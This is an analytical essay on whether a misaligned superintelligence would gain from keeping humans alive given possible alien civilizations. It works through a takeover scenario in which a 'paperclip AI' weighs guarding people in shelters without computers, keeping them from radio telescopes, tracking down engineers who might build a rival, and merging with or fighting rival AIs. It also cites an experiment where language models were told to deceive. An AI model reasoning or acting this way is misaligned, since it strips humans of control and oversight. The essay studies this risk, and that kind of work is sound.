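The estimate of speed depends on alien territory being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) argues that some expansion might be almost invisible from far away. Ivliev, an independent researcher, imagines civilizations that spread by sending out small machines that repair themselves, use local materials and keep replication under control. Accelerating a probe of about 10 kilograms to 1% of the speed of light would take as much energy as a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth's orbit gathers in a few hours. At that speed, the probe could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, less than 0.1% of the galaxy's age.

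Ivliev still thinks that an old civilization near us would have left something in the solar system. Since nobody has found anything, Ivliev concludes that probably no old, stable civilization arose in the part of the galaxy from which it could have reached us. We can infer little from this about aliens a billion light-years away.

If distant expansion is hard to see, our not seeing aliens doesn't rule out that they expand slowly. Slower expansion would hardly change the date of a meeting, because in the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, slower civilizations are proportionally closer together. But each civilization's territory shrinks with the cube of the expansion speed, so at a fifth of the speed, each would end up with 1/125 as many galaxies.

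Hanson and colleagues assume that we would notice if aliens controlled our region of space. If that assumption is wrong, we might already be inside alien territory, and the AI could meet aliens almost as soon as it left Earth.

### What a superintelligence could find out

The AI would have better evidence than we do. It could study how life begins, look for a second origin of life on Mars or the icy moons, and find out whether planets around red dwarfs can support complex organisms. A second origin so close to Earth would show that at least one step toward intelligent life is easy. The AI would also build ships and learn how fast they can travel between galaxies.

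The AI might learn less from astronomy. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson estimates that the nearest visible alien territory, if there were any, would typically cover between 0.1% and 10% of the sky, at a distance of around a billion light-years. An AI could easily search for something that size. But if a civilization a billion light-years away expands at 90% of the speed of light, its first light takes a billion years to arrive and its ships take about 1.1 billion, ignoring the expansion of the universe. It would therefore be visible for only about the last 100 million years before its ships arrive. Assuming that speed and an average arrival date for humanity, Olson expects only 0.01 to 0.04 visible civilizations in the whole sky. Searching the whole sky and finding nothing would therefore barely change the AI's estimate of whether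 and when it would meet aliens.

Observations also can't tell the AI which rule to use for reasoning from its own existence. Cook prefers to ask how an agent should bet. Suppose an agent's exact copies elsewhere in the universe will all choose as it does, and the agent takes this into account. It has more copies in universes where civilizations are common, so its choice has larger effects there. Cook finds that if such an agent cares about the total amount of good in the universe, it should act as if it will almost certainly have neighbors, though only about 40 in the region it could affect. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, could reason the same way. If it cared about the average instead of the total, Cook's results suggest that it should act as if it were probably alone. Conflict can reverse the conclusion for agents that care about totals, because they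 can achieve less in a universe where neighbors are likely to fight them.

So *p* could move a long way in either direction as the AI learns more, and two AIs with the same evidence but different rules could disagree completely. The AI can't always wait until it knows more. If engineers are about to switch on a rival, it has to act at once, with an estimate of *p* that may be little better than ours. It can take longer to decide whether to keep humans alive, as long as it guards them in the meantime.

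### Why only a very patient AI would care

A meeting 200 million years from now matters only to an AI that cares about what happens that far in the future. If an AI values each year's results one part in a million less than the previous year's, the value of anything shrinks by a factor of e^200, or about 10^87, over 200 million years. It would value having all 4 billion galaxies at the end of that time less than having a single atom today.

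| Discount per year | Value left after 200 million years | Value left after 2 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a million | About 1 part in 10^87 | About 1 part in 10^869 |
| One part in 100 million | 14% | 2 parts in a billion |
| One part in a billion | 82% | 14% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

An AI that discounts the future by one part in a million per year would lose less than a ten-millionth of what it values from a month's delay. It could therefore still keep humans alive while giving up very little, but aliens would not be its reason for doing so. The same arithmetic applies if the AI doesn't discount the future at all but thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year.

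An AI like this wouldn't care much about distant galaxies either, since reaching them also takes hundreds of millions or billions of years. It would want the Milky Way and perhaps a few neighboring galaxies. The estimates in the previous section assumed an AI that doesn't discount the future at all, and the date of the meeting hardly matters to that AI. Any AI patient enough to want billions of galaxies would also consider the aliens it will meet while expanding.

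### Three values for *p*

The values below are illustrations for a patient AI, not measurements. The last two columns show how much the AI would need to gain from meeting aliens to make up for guarding humans or letting a rival exist. As in the earlier example, the AI gives up about one ten-millionth of everything to guard humans and a tenth to let a rival exist.

| | *p* | Who might hold this view | Benefit needed to repay guarding humans | Benefit needed to repay sharing with a rival |
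|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | Someone who uses self-sampling and is pessimistic about alien life | 2 millionths of everything | Twice everything |
| Middle | 0.5 | Someone undecided between the two rules | 2 ten-millionths | A fifth |
| High | 0.99 | Someone who uses self-indication | 1 ten-millionth | A tenth |

The meeting could be far off even if *p* is high. In one possible future that Cook describes, there are about 150 grabby civilizations in a region the size of the observable universe, and the median wait before one becomes visible from Earth is 20 billion years.

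## Work out what a meeting would be like and what a rival does to the AI's position

Two expanding civilizations that meet could fight, trade, merge or stop at a border. How much the AI would mind having a rival on Earth depends partly on which of these it expects.

### Kinds of meeting

In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, every civilization expands at the same speed and stops wherever it touches another, and the border between them never moves. Soares similarly writes in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* that the part of the universe open to Earth's descendants ends at another civilization's "well-defended borders", unless the expansion of space cuts it off first.

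Neighbors with a fixed border could still trade, though they would ship few goods. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that moving materials between stars would use more resources than making them locally, and that civilizations would mainly want information from each other. They could trade favors without shipping anything, with each using its star systems to make whatever those systems suit best. They could also merge into one successor that ran both territories.

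They would have plenty of time to arrange this. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Robin Hanson describes civilizations communing for 100 billion years after they meet. He also suggests, in a post reprinted in *Our Future*, that two grabby civilizations may have received messages from dozens of the same quiet ones before they meet. Those messages could give them common reference points for a settlement.

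Lane expects less friendly contact. He thinks an old civilization would hide, send self-copying probes to watch other planets, and destroy any civilization there once the danger it posed outweighed the value of studying it. Hanson has doubted that a similar arrangement would last, arguing that a hidden hunter would sometimes try to expand quickly through a region it seemed to control, and that once this worked, the other hunters would have little chance of stopping it. But if Lane is right and the probes are already here, the AI could meet aliens within years.

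### Attack and defense between galaxies

A border stays where it is only if neither side would gain by attacking across it. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) analyzes a war between two equally advanced civilizations that each control a whole galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart, which is the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Large galaxies on either side of an alien border would often be a few million light-years apart. Millidge, an AI researcher who says he is not a physicist, considers three weapons.

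The first is a giant laser, which gives no warning because the first light to reach the defender is the attack. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The laser could destroy planets and anything built around a star, since their orbits are predictable, but it would almost always miss machinery that had changed course at random in the meantime.

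The second is a missile moving at close to the speed of light, which can correct its aim as it approaches. At 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive about 250,000 years after the first light from its launch. The defender can make it miss without destroying it, by pushing it slightly with a laser or damaging its sensors, and this takes far less energy than the launch did.

The third is an invasion fleet, which has to slow down when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, consider a probe whose only payload is a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. They calculate that to stop from 80% of the speed of light with a fusion rocket, the probe would need a mass of about 13.6 metric tons before braking, roughly 450,000 times its payload. An invader would also point its exhaust at the defenders for thousands of years while braking.

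Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would use much less energy than its attacker. To prepare, the defender would spread out into billions of moving habitats, which would waste some energy and slow communication. An attacker would probably lose more in the war than it could gain from the conquered galaxy, so a paperclip AI would make more paperclips by staying at home. Rob Wiblin, presenting Millidge's analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, adds that even an attacker with a specific grievance could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating or trading.

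An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, objects that over such a distance a laser beam would spread to millions of kilometers wide, not the few hundred that Millidge describes. The objection is right for his transmitters, which are thousands of kilometers across. With near-infrared light, a transmitter 10,000 kilometers wide would produce a beam over 2 million kilometers wide at the target. A beam as narrow as Millidge's would need a transmitter about half as wide as the distance from Earth to the sun, which a civilization that had surrounded its star with machinery might be able to build. Either way, the laser remains dangerous to planets and nearly useless against things that move unpredictably.

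Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that surprise attacks, for instance with asteroids, would come from many directions, that defenders couldn't fall back and regroup, and that they might never learn whom to strike in return. Much of the difference comes from Branwen's focus on systems with vulnerable planets. Millidge agrees that planets are easy to hit, but he thinks attack and defense are much more evenly matched between neighboring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy.

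Other civilizations could make an attack riskier still. According to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*, the economics graduate student Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that even far more advanced aliens would be very unlikely to attack, because neighboring civilizations might see the attack and join the battle.

If Millidge is right, the two sides would mostly fight over galaxies that both reached at about the same time, before either had fortified them. Suppose fortifying a galaxy takes a million years, and the two fronts move at half the speed of light and meet after a billion years. The contested zone on the AI's side would then be half a million light-years deep, at the edge of a territory with a radius of 500 million light-years, which is about 0.3% of the territory's volume. If Millidge is wrong, the AI could lose far more.

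### How an alien differs from an Earth-born rival

The paperclip AI might use the same methods to deal with an alien and an Earth-born thumbtack AI, but the two threaten it in different ways.

| | Alien AI | Earth-born rival |
|---|---|---|
| Can the AI prevent it? | No | Yes, if it acts early enough |
| Territory | Already has its own | Takes a share of the AI's |
| Technology | Probably equal | Behind at first, perhaps not for long |
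| Distance between them | Millions of light-years | Perhaps the same planet |
| Attack and defense | Strongly favors the defender | Much more even |

Aliens reduce how much the AI can hope to own, and all it can do about that is expand quickly. By the time the AI and the aliens meet, both will probably have the best technology that physics allows, which Hanson guesses takes a few million years to reach. A rival on Earth would take a share of whatever territory the AI ends up with. If that is 30 million galaxies, giving the rival a tenth loses the AI 3 million, whether or not there are aliens beyond them.

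The rival also has to act early to get such a large share. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the sun's energy would be enough to launch probes that begin settling the entire reachable universe. Once the AI had built enough solar collectors, a rival that seized them for a day could launch such probes too.

It would then be very hard to stop. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists spreading through space by sending out small "seeds", which grow into colonies that send out more seeds. Hanson told the computer scientist Wei Dai, in an email about the paper, that the resources needed to catch colonists who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson and Dai agreed that only other colonists in the same area could enforce any rules.

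An AI that launches first has this advantage over any later rival. Suppose humans build a rival a million years after the AI's probes have left. The rival might win the Milky Way, where attack and defense are closer to even, but its ships would find the AI's machines already established in other galaxies. The Milky Way would be one 30-millionth of the AI's territory, so even if the rival has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping past the guards, the expected loss is about 3 parts in 100 trillion. That is far less than the billionth that the AI might give up to support humans. The earlier estimate of one ten-millionth assumed that a rival would always get a tenth of everything, so it applies mainly to the years before the AI's probes are on their way. The AI could keep people in shelters without computers during those years and relax the guard afterward.

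This assumes that the AI's distant copies stay loyal to its goals. Lane argues that colonies hundreds or thousands of light-years apart would diverge and might come to fear one another. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* rejects a similar account of conflict by Phil Torres, a critic of space settlement. Millidge assumes that constant error correction would keep an AI civilization unified. If error correction failed, the AI would face rivals it had created, and killing humans wouldn't remove them.

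### What a delay loses at the border

Preventing a rival, bargaining with one or sheltering humans could each delay the AI's expansion. We can estimate how much territory the AI would lose to aliens because of a delay by assuming that it has alien neighbors on all sides, that it and they expand at the same speed, and that space itself isn't expanding.

If the AI starts Δ years late, its front is behind by the distance it covers in Δ years. Both fronts move at the same speed, so each closes half of this extra gap before they meet. The border therefore ends up nearer to Earth by half the distance the AI covers in Δ years.

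Let *T* be the time to the meeting. The delay reduces the radius of the AI's territory by a fraction of Δ/(2*T*). Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the territory's volume shrinks by about three times that fraction, or 1.5Δ/*T*.

| Delay | Share of territory lost if *T* is 1 billion years | If *T* is 200 million years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.13 billionths | 0.63 billionths |
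| One year | 1.5 billionths | 7.5 billionths |
| 100 years | 150 billionths | 750 billionths |

The previous section's rough figure for a month, a quarter of a billionth, was twice as high because it treated the meeting date as fixed. A late AI also meets its neighbor slightly later, and so recovers half of the lost ground. The formula understates the loss where the two fronts meet at an angle, and the expansion of space adds a few percent if the wait is a billion years.

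Aliens therefore give the AI little reason to hurry. If it expects to own 30 million galaxies after a billion-year wait, a one-year delay loses it about 4.5 billion stars, or less than a twentieth of one galaxy. It would have to delay for about 70 million years to lose as much as it would by giving a rival a tenth of everything. If the wait is 200 million years, it would have to delay for about 14 million. So if the AI could prevent a rival by spending a century tracking down every engineer who might build one, the prospect of aliens wouldn't be a good reason not to.

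Expanding more slowly is much worse for the AI than starting late. If the AI and its neighbors start together but its front moves 1% more slowly than theirs the whole way, it loses about 1.5% of its territory. If they meet after a billion years, that is as bad as starting 10 million years late. A rival could therefore do the AI a lot of damage if the rival's existence slowed their joint expansion even slightly.

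### Whether expecting aliens makes the AI harsher

Expecting to meet aliens gives the AI a reason to treat a rival more harshly. Two AIs with different goals might slow each other down by fighting or by diverting resources to watch each other. They would also be divided when they reached the border with the aliens, and an alien could offer one of them a deal at the other's expense.

Hanson describes a related danger in *An Alien War Nightmare*, a 2022 post that is also in *Our Future*. He expects the side with more resources nearby to win fights between advanced civilizations. A civilization that taxed its interior and sent the resources to its border could gain enough of an advantage there that its neighbor would flee or surrender. If it then advanced at about 2% of the speed of light, he thinks it might take the neighbor's entire territory before the expansion of space separated them, roughly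 100 billion years from now.

Long before they knew anything about their neighbors, young civilizations would have to decide how much to fear this. Hanson thinks fear might push them to form strong central governments and send vast resources to the border, most of which would be wasted if the other side had done the same. An AI that reasoned this way would want nobody on Earth to be able to refuse its taxes. Hanson also points out that where three civilizations meet, two could ally against the third and divide its territory. A rival that held part of the AI's region could likewise ally with aliens against the AI.

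The nightmare requires several conditions at once. Military resources must be easy to move quickly and hard to turn back to peaceful uses, and defenders must have little advantage. Governments must be strong enough to tax their interiors but too weak to stop their own side from surrendering. Millidge's analysis gives reason to doubt that defenders would have little advantage.

An army advancing at 2% of the speed of light would also be too slow to take all of a territory a billion light-years wide. Because space is expanding, light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light-years. The army would get roughly 2% as far, or about 300 million light-years. That is less than a third of the way across the territory, though the AI could still lose a lot.

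Hanson's 1998 model also weakens the claim that division slows expansion. In the model, nobody enforces property rights in unsettled space, and only colonists who keep up the highest sustainable speed stay near the front. Hanson told Dai that if property rights had any effect, they would reduce the speed. Two AIs racing each other for galaxies might therefore expand at least as fast as one AI alone, though they might waste more of what they found. Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, but Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long.

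A value handshake is a more direct answer to the argument. If the two AIs merge, their successor can send resources wherever the border needs them and, as Alexander noted, present a united front to outsiders. Making the deal hold is a separate problem, but if it holds, the successor should expand as fast and defend itself as well as a single AI would.

The difference matters most when the rival is already running. In the earlier example, the paperclip AI expects 54% of everything from a war and 60% from a split. If aliens would take a tenth of a divided region but none of a united one, its share after a split also falls to 54%, and any bargaining losses make war the better choice. A merger avoids the loss to aliens and leaves the paperclip AI with at least 60%, before bargaining losses. Expecting aliens therefore gives an AI more reason to fight if it doesn't trust handshakes, and more reason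 to merge rather than divide the territory if it does.

Neither case gives the AI a reason to let a rival arise if it can prevent one. At best, a merged successor is as strong at the border as the paperclip AI would have been alone.

Living humans don't divide the AI's region in this way, because they can't hold territory against it. An alien might still try to use them. Hanson thinks advanced civilizations might sometimes conquer weaker ones through malicious messages, though he doubts this is common. A message to humans might contain the design of an AI, so the guards would have to keep people away from radio telescopes as well as computers. This would add almost nothing to *g*.

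The hidden watchers Lane describes would give the AI a stronger reason to silence people, since he argues that even an innocent broadcast could reveal a civilization's position to a more powerful one. But this matters only if the AI means to stay hidden, and an AI that is rebuilding galaxies has already revealed its position.

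## Ask whether needing to bargain with aliens makes a deal on Earth cheaper

A merger helps the two AIs only if both keep the deal, and they need bargaining machinery to ensure that. If the paperclip AI has to build this machinery for aliens anyway, that could change its choice on Earth, depending on what the machinery has to do and what share of the resources a deal requires would go into building it.

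### Why two rational AIs might still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states would go to war if their leaders weighed the losses carefully. Both sides lose something by fighting, so some settlement should leave both better off, and Fearon wanted to know what could stop them from agreeing on one. Suppose again that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning and that war would destroy a tenth of everything. On average, war leaves the paperclip AI with 54% and the thumbtack AI with 36%, so both would do better under any split that gives the paperclip AI between 54% and 64%.

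One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and can get better terms by exaggerating. If the thumbtack AI also believes it has a 60% chance of winning, both AIs want at least 54%, and no split satisfies them. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by telling them how good its forces were, because they had no reason to believe it, and Japan might have ruined its plans by revealing them.

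Another obstacle is that the two sides may be unable to make binding promises. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

AIs on the same planet could face this problem. Suppose the paperclip AI would win 80% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if the thumbtack AI did, and that fighting would destroy a tenth of everything at stake. The paperclip AI then has a reason to break any deal that gives it less than 72%, and the thumbtack AI has a reason to break any deal that gives it less than 54%. Those shares add up to 126%, so no deal can give both AIs enough.

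A rival that is catching up creates a similar problem even if neither side gains from a surprise attack. Suppose the paperclip AI would win 99% of the time today but only 60% of the time next year. If it fights today, it expects to keep 89% of everything. If it waits, the thumbtack AI will be able to demand a split that leaves the paperclip AI only 54%. A patient AI gains almost nothing from one year of peace on better terms, so it attacks now. The thumbtack AI expects less than 1% from a war today and would promise to settle for 5% forever, but next year it would have a reason to break that promise. Fearon stresses that the declining side may attack to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

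A deal can even create the shift in power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. If the paperclip AI let the thumbtack AI have a tenth of the sun's output, the thumbtack AI would soon have enough energy to launch its own probes to other galaxies. The thumbtack AI could reduce the paperclip AI's fears by giving up some of its new strength, as Fearon notes rising states have sometimes done, but it would have to prove that it had really done so.

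Fearon's remaining obstacle is that some goods can't be divided. He found this less convincing, because states can usually make side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this is really the problem of binding promises again. Suppose both AIs want a machine that only one of them can use. They could draw lots at 60–40 odds, and both would expect to do better than by fighting, since a lottery destroys nothing. But they would need some way to make the loser hand over the machine.

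Powell also thinks hidden information is a poor explanation for long wars. After several years, the two sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength and still keep fighting. He adds that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. An AI that could read its rival's mind but couldn't hold it to a deal might likewise conclude that it should attack.

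### What each part of the machinery does

| Obstacle | What it looks like between two AIs | Machinery that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Each exaggerates its chance of winning | Inspection of each other's minds and weapons |
| Promises that don't bind | One breaks the deal when it gets the chance | Programs that depend on each other's code, or a jointly built successor |
| Goods that can't be divided | Both want the same machine | A lottery that both must honor, or a successor with both goals |

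Inspecting another AI's mind could help with trusting its promises as well as getting information. If the paperclip AI can see that the thumbtack AI will keep its word even when breaking it would be to its advantage, it doesn't need anyone to enforce the deal. But an AI that knows it can't get away with breaking its word has to be built differently from one that only says it won't. A small example from game theory shows how they differ.

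### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs below, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, and takes 2 away from the other.

| | Thumbtack AI cooperates | Thumbtack AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI cooperates** | 2 each | Paperclip AI gets 0, thumbtack AI gets 3 |
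| **Paperclip AI defects** | Paperclip AI gets 3, thumbtack AI gets 0 | 1 each |

If they play once, both defect and get 1. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program, which can read the other's program before it chooses. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 2. If the thumbtack AI submits anything else, the paperclip AI's program defects, and the thumbtack AI gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

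Cooperation that depends on having identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the programs would make them defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two AIs that developed in different galaxies would be very unlikely to write identical code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. A result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents two FairBots from waiting for each other forever. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system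 can also prove the statement. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the mathematics it relies on is sound. It can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different systems of logic. This makes it a better model for dealing with aliens, though searching for proofs about something as complicated as a superintelligence could take an enormous amount of computing.

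Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its choice. If the probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other about 20 layers deep on average before one layer cooperates, and then every layer above it does too. The obvious three-player version fails because each simulation has a 95% chance of running two others, so it starts 1.9 new ones on average and the number keeps growing. An AI that had to satisfy both an Earth-born rival and an alien would need a better program.

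None of these programs determines who gets what. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can support any achievable outcome in which every player gets at least as much as it would if the others punished it as harshly as they could. If the worst punishment is war, a 54–46 split and a 64–36 split could both be stable. The AIs therefore have to agree on a rule for dividing resources before they bind themselves. If the paperclip AI commits to accepting no less than 62% and the thumbtack AI commits to accepting no less than 42%, their incompatible commitments cause the war.

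### How far current AI has got

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read strategies written as code. They gave 12 models 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

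That would not be good enough for a value handshake. If the paperclip AI had a 12% chance of trusting a cheater that then took everything, a deal for a 60% share would be worth about 53% to it, slightly less than the 54% it expects from war. Superintelligences would presumably read code far better than a 2025 language model, but they would be reading minds much larger than these short programs, and possibly ones designed to mislead them.

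Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for each other to read, over ten rounds of rewriting. Models instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more than the others did, and only they used feints, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. The experiment used one model and ten runs for each pairing, so it is weak evidence about deception in general. The researchers also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning agents could see each other's strategies and still failed to settle on cooperation.

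### A successor that both trust

In Tennenholtz's game, a computer runs exactly the programs the players submit. Two superintelligences have no such computer, so the thumbtack AI could show the paperclip AI one program and run another, or keep a hidden copy of itself that had never agreed to anything.

The two AIs could make such a computer by building a successor together. Each AI checks every part of the design and watches the construction, and then both hand over their factories, weapons and probes. Afterward, neither has the means to break the deal. The successor wants both paperclips and thumbtacks, so it also has less need to divide things that don't divide well. Hidden copies remain a problem, but a copy without factories would be much easier to deal with than an equally powerful rival.

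In a note to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this may seem like a lot of hassle. They think the AIs might do it anyway, because so many deals become possible once each side can be certain the other won't cheat.

Without a merger, each AI might have to arm itself against the other forever. Powell shows that states may prefer war if deterring an enemy forever uses up more resources than trying to eliminate it. In the 60–40 example, war destroys a tenth of the paperclip AI's share, so the AI does better by fighting if it would otherwise devote more than a tenth to weapons and monitoring. Spending on weapons and monitoring belongs in *v*, the cost of one further deal. Expecting aliens would hardly reduce this spending, since weapons at a border millions of light-years away don't protect the AI from a rival on Earth.

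### Why humans would be outside the deal

The same machinery works badly for people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world in which humans legally own most things, alongside much smarter AIs, to a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the laws require most property to be used for their benefit. Nobody could say when this arrangement would end, but humans would soon hold nearly all the power. Two AIs dividing Earth would likewise not need to agree that most of it belonged to people who couldn't fight back.

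FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain by defecting. PrudentBot, another program by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. People who can't read a superintelligence's code can't make their behavior depend on it. In this game they therefore resemble a program that always cooperates or one that always defects, and PrudentBot defects against both.

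An AI that used FairBot's rule might cooperate with people if it could prove that they would cooperate with it. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer that rule to PrudentBot's. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it gains more than FairBot does from everyone who can't punish it.

### When aliens would change the choice

Without aliens, a deal with an Earth-born rival is better for the AI than preventing or defeating it if

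*s* + *v* + *F* < *w*.

The left side adds the rival's share, the cost of the deal and the one-off cost of the machinery. If the AI will meet aliens with probability *p* and will then have to build the machinery anyway, building it now adds to its costs only if there are no aliens. The expected extra cost is therefore (1 − *p*)*F*, and the condition becomes

*s* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*F* < *w*.

The chance of meeting aliens changes the AI's choice only if *w* is between the second total and the first, a range *pF* wide. Suppose the rival would get a tenth of everything (*s* = 0.10), the deal would use up a thousandth (*v* = 0.001), the machinery would use up a hundredth (*F* = 0.01), and the chance of meeting aliens is 90% (*p* = 0.9). The AI would then make a deal if *w* is above 0.102, compared with 0.111 if there were no chance of meeting aliens.

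| Situation | *w* | Cost of a deal without aliens | Cost of a deal with aliens | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans who can't threaten the AI might build a rival | Close to 0 | 0.111 | 0.102 | Prevents the rival either way |
| A rival is running, has a 10% chance of winning, and war would destroy 1% | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.102 | Fights without aliens, makes a deal with them |
| A rival is running, has a 40% chance of winning, and war would destroy 10% | 0.46 | 0.411 | 0.402 | Makes a deal either way |

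The middle row shows a real effect, but only under narrow conditions. If the rival's share equals its chance of winning, the AI loses that share on average whether it fights or bargains, so it only has to compare what war would destroy with what bargaining would use up. An AI with a 90% chance of winning switches from fighting to bargaining because of aliens only if war would destroy between about 0.2% and 1.2% of everything. It would avoid a more destructive war even if it didn't expect to meet aliens, and it would still fight a less destructive one.

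Even if the machinery for bargaining took no resources, a deal with helpless humans would still lose the AI far more than guarding them would.

### How large the machinery is likely to be

The figure of 0.01 for *F* is invented and probably too high. It amounts to 40 million of 4 billion galaxies. By the estimate of what a late start loses at an alien border, an AI with a billion years to wait would lose that many only if it delayed its expansion by almost 7 million years. If it could develop the machinery in a century, *F* would be about 150 billionths, and the band in which aliens matter would be about 135 billionths wide.

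*F* could be larger if becoming trustworthy made the AI worse at expanding. Suppose a mind that others can check has to think a little more slowly, and this slows the AI's front by two-thirds of a percent all the way to the border. The AI would then lose about 1% of its territory.

But an AI that spreads across millions of galaxies might need much of this machinery even if it were alone. It has to check that each new version of itself keeps its goals and that copies a million light-years away haven't changed theirs. If it already has tools for reading minds and binding successors, *F* covers only what it must add to deal with strangers, so needing to bargain with aliens saves it fewer resources on a deal on Earth.

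### If the AI can build the machinery later

An AI that expects to meet aliens in a billion years doesn't need to be ready for them today. Building the machinery early saves it what it would otherwise have to give up later, which may be less than *F* because by then the AI would have better technology and more minds to work on the problem.

The AI may not need a way to make binding promises to aliens. If Millidge is right about defense between galaxies, two civilizations could stop at a border without one. Expecting that kind of meeting would not make a deal on Earth any easier.

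Some methods that work on a rival from Earth might also fail on an alien. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs probably run on similar chips and learned from similar data, and each can examine the other's hardware. An alien mind might share nothing with them but mathematics, which would favor methods like FairBot's over tools for reading a particular kind of neural network. An alien might also refuse to let a stranger inspect its mind.

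Each of the rows below changes one assumption in the example, with *p* still at 0.9.

| Assumption | Saving because of aliens | The AI makes a deal if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reuses all the machinery, and every meeting requires it | 0.009 | 0.102 |
| Only half the machinery works on aliens, or only half the meetings require it | 0.0045 | 0.1065 |
| The AI values the future one part in a billion less each year and meets aliens after a billion years | 0.0033 | 0.1077 |
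| Building the machinery later would take a tenth of the resources | 0.0009 | 0.1101 |
| There are no aliens | 0 | 0.111 |

### Practice on a local rival

The AI might learn something from bargaining on Earth that it couldn't learn alone. Millions of years of theory may be a poor substitute for one deal with a real opponent that wants to cheat. We can count this practice as a further benefit of the deal, equal to the chance of meeting aliens, times how much practice lowers the chance that talks with them fail, times what the AI loses if those talks fail.

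Suppose practice lowers the chance of failure by ten percentage points. If the two sides would fight only over the contested zone at the border, about 0.3% of the AI's territory, the practice is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.003, or about 0.0003. Even if the AI would lose half its territory when bargaining failed, the practice would be worth 0.045, less than half of the tenth it would have to give the rival. The AI could also practice more safely by building small AIs with different goals and bargaining with them inside computers it controls.

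The AI also benefits from practice only if it survives its first attempt. It could lose everything before leaving the solar system if it made a mistake with the thumbtack AI, while a mistake with an alien a billion years later would probably lose it only some territory along a border.

Bargaining on Earth might even hurt its position with aliens. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight wars they would rather avoid because conceding would make others think they could be pushed around. If aliens learned that the paperclip AI had given a tenth of everything to a much weaker rival, they might demand more. This matters only if they can't inspect its mind to see how much it would concede.

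### Training AIs to bargain better

Some people who work on AI safety propose preparing for failure by shaping how a misaligned AI would deal with other powerful agents, namely humans who can still fight back, other misaligned AIs, and aliens, some of whom might want things that humans also value. One suggestion is to make sure that the AI isn't spiteful, meaning that it doesn't want others to fail as an end in itself. Training it only on zero-sum games might make it spiteful. Another suggestion is to give it a harmless extra goal that it would protect as strongly as its main one, so that anyone who wanted to threaten it would threaten the harmless goal instead.

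The models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment wrote different kinds of programs depending on whether they were told to cooperate, deceive or maximize their score. That suggests people can influence how an AI bargains, but an instruction is easy to replace. Nobody knows whether an AI's trained disposition would last through a takeover and a billion years of redesign.

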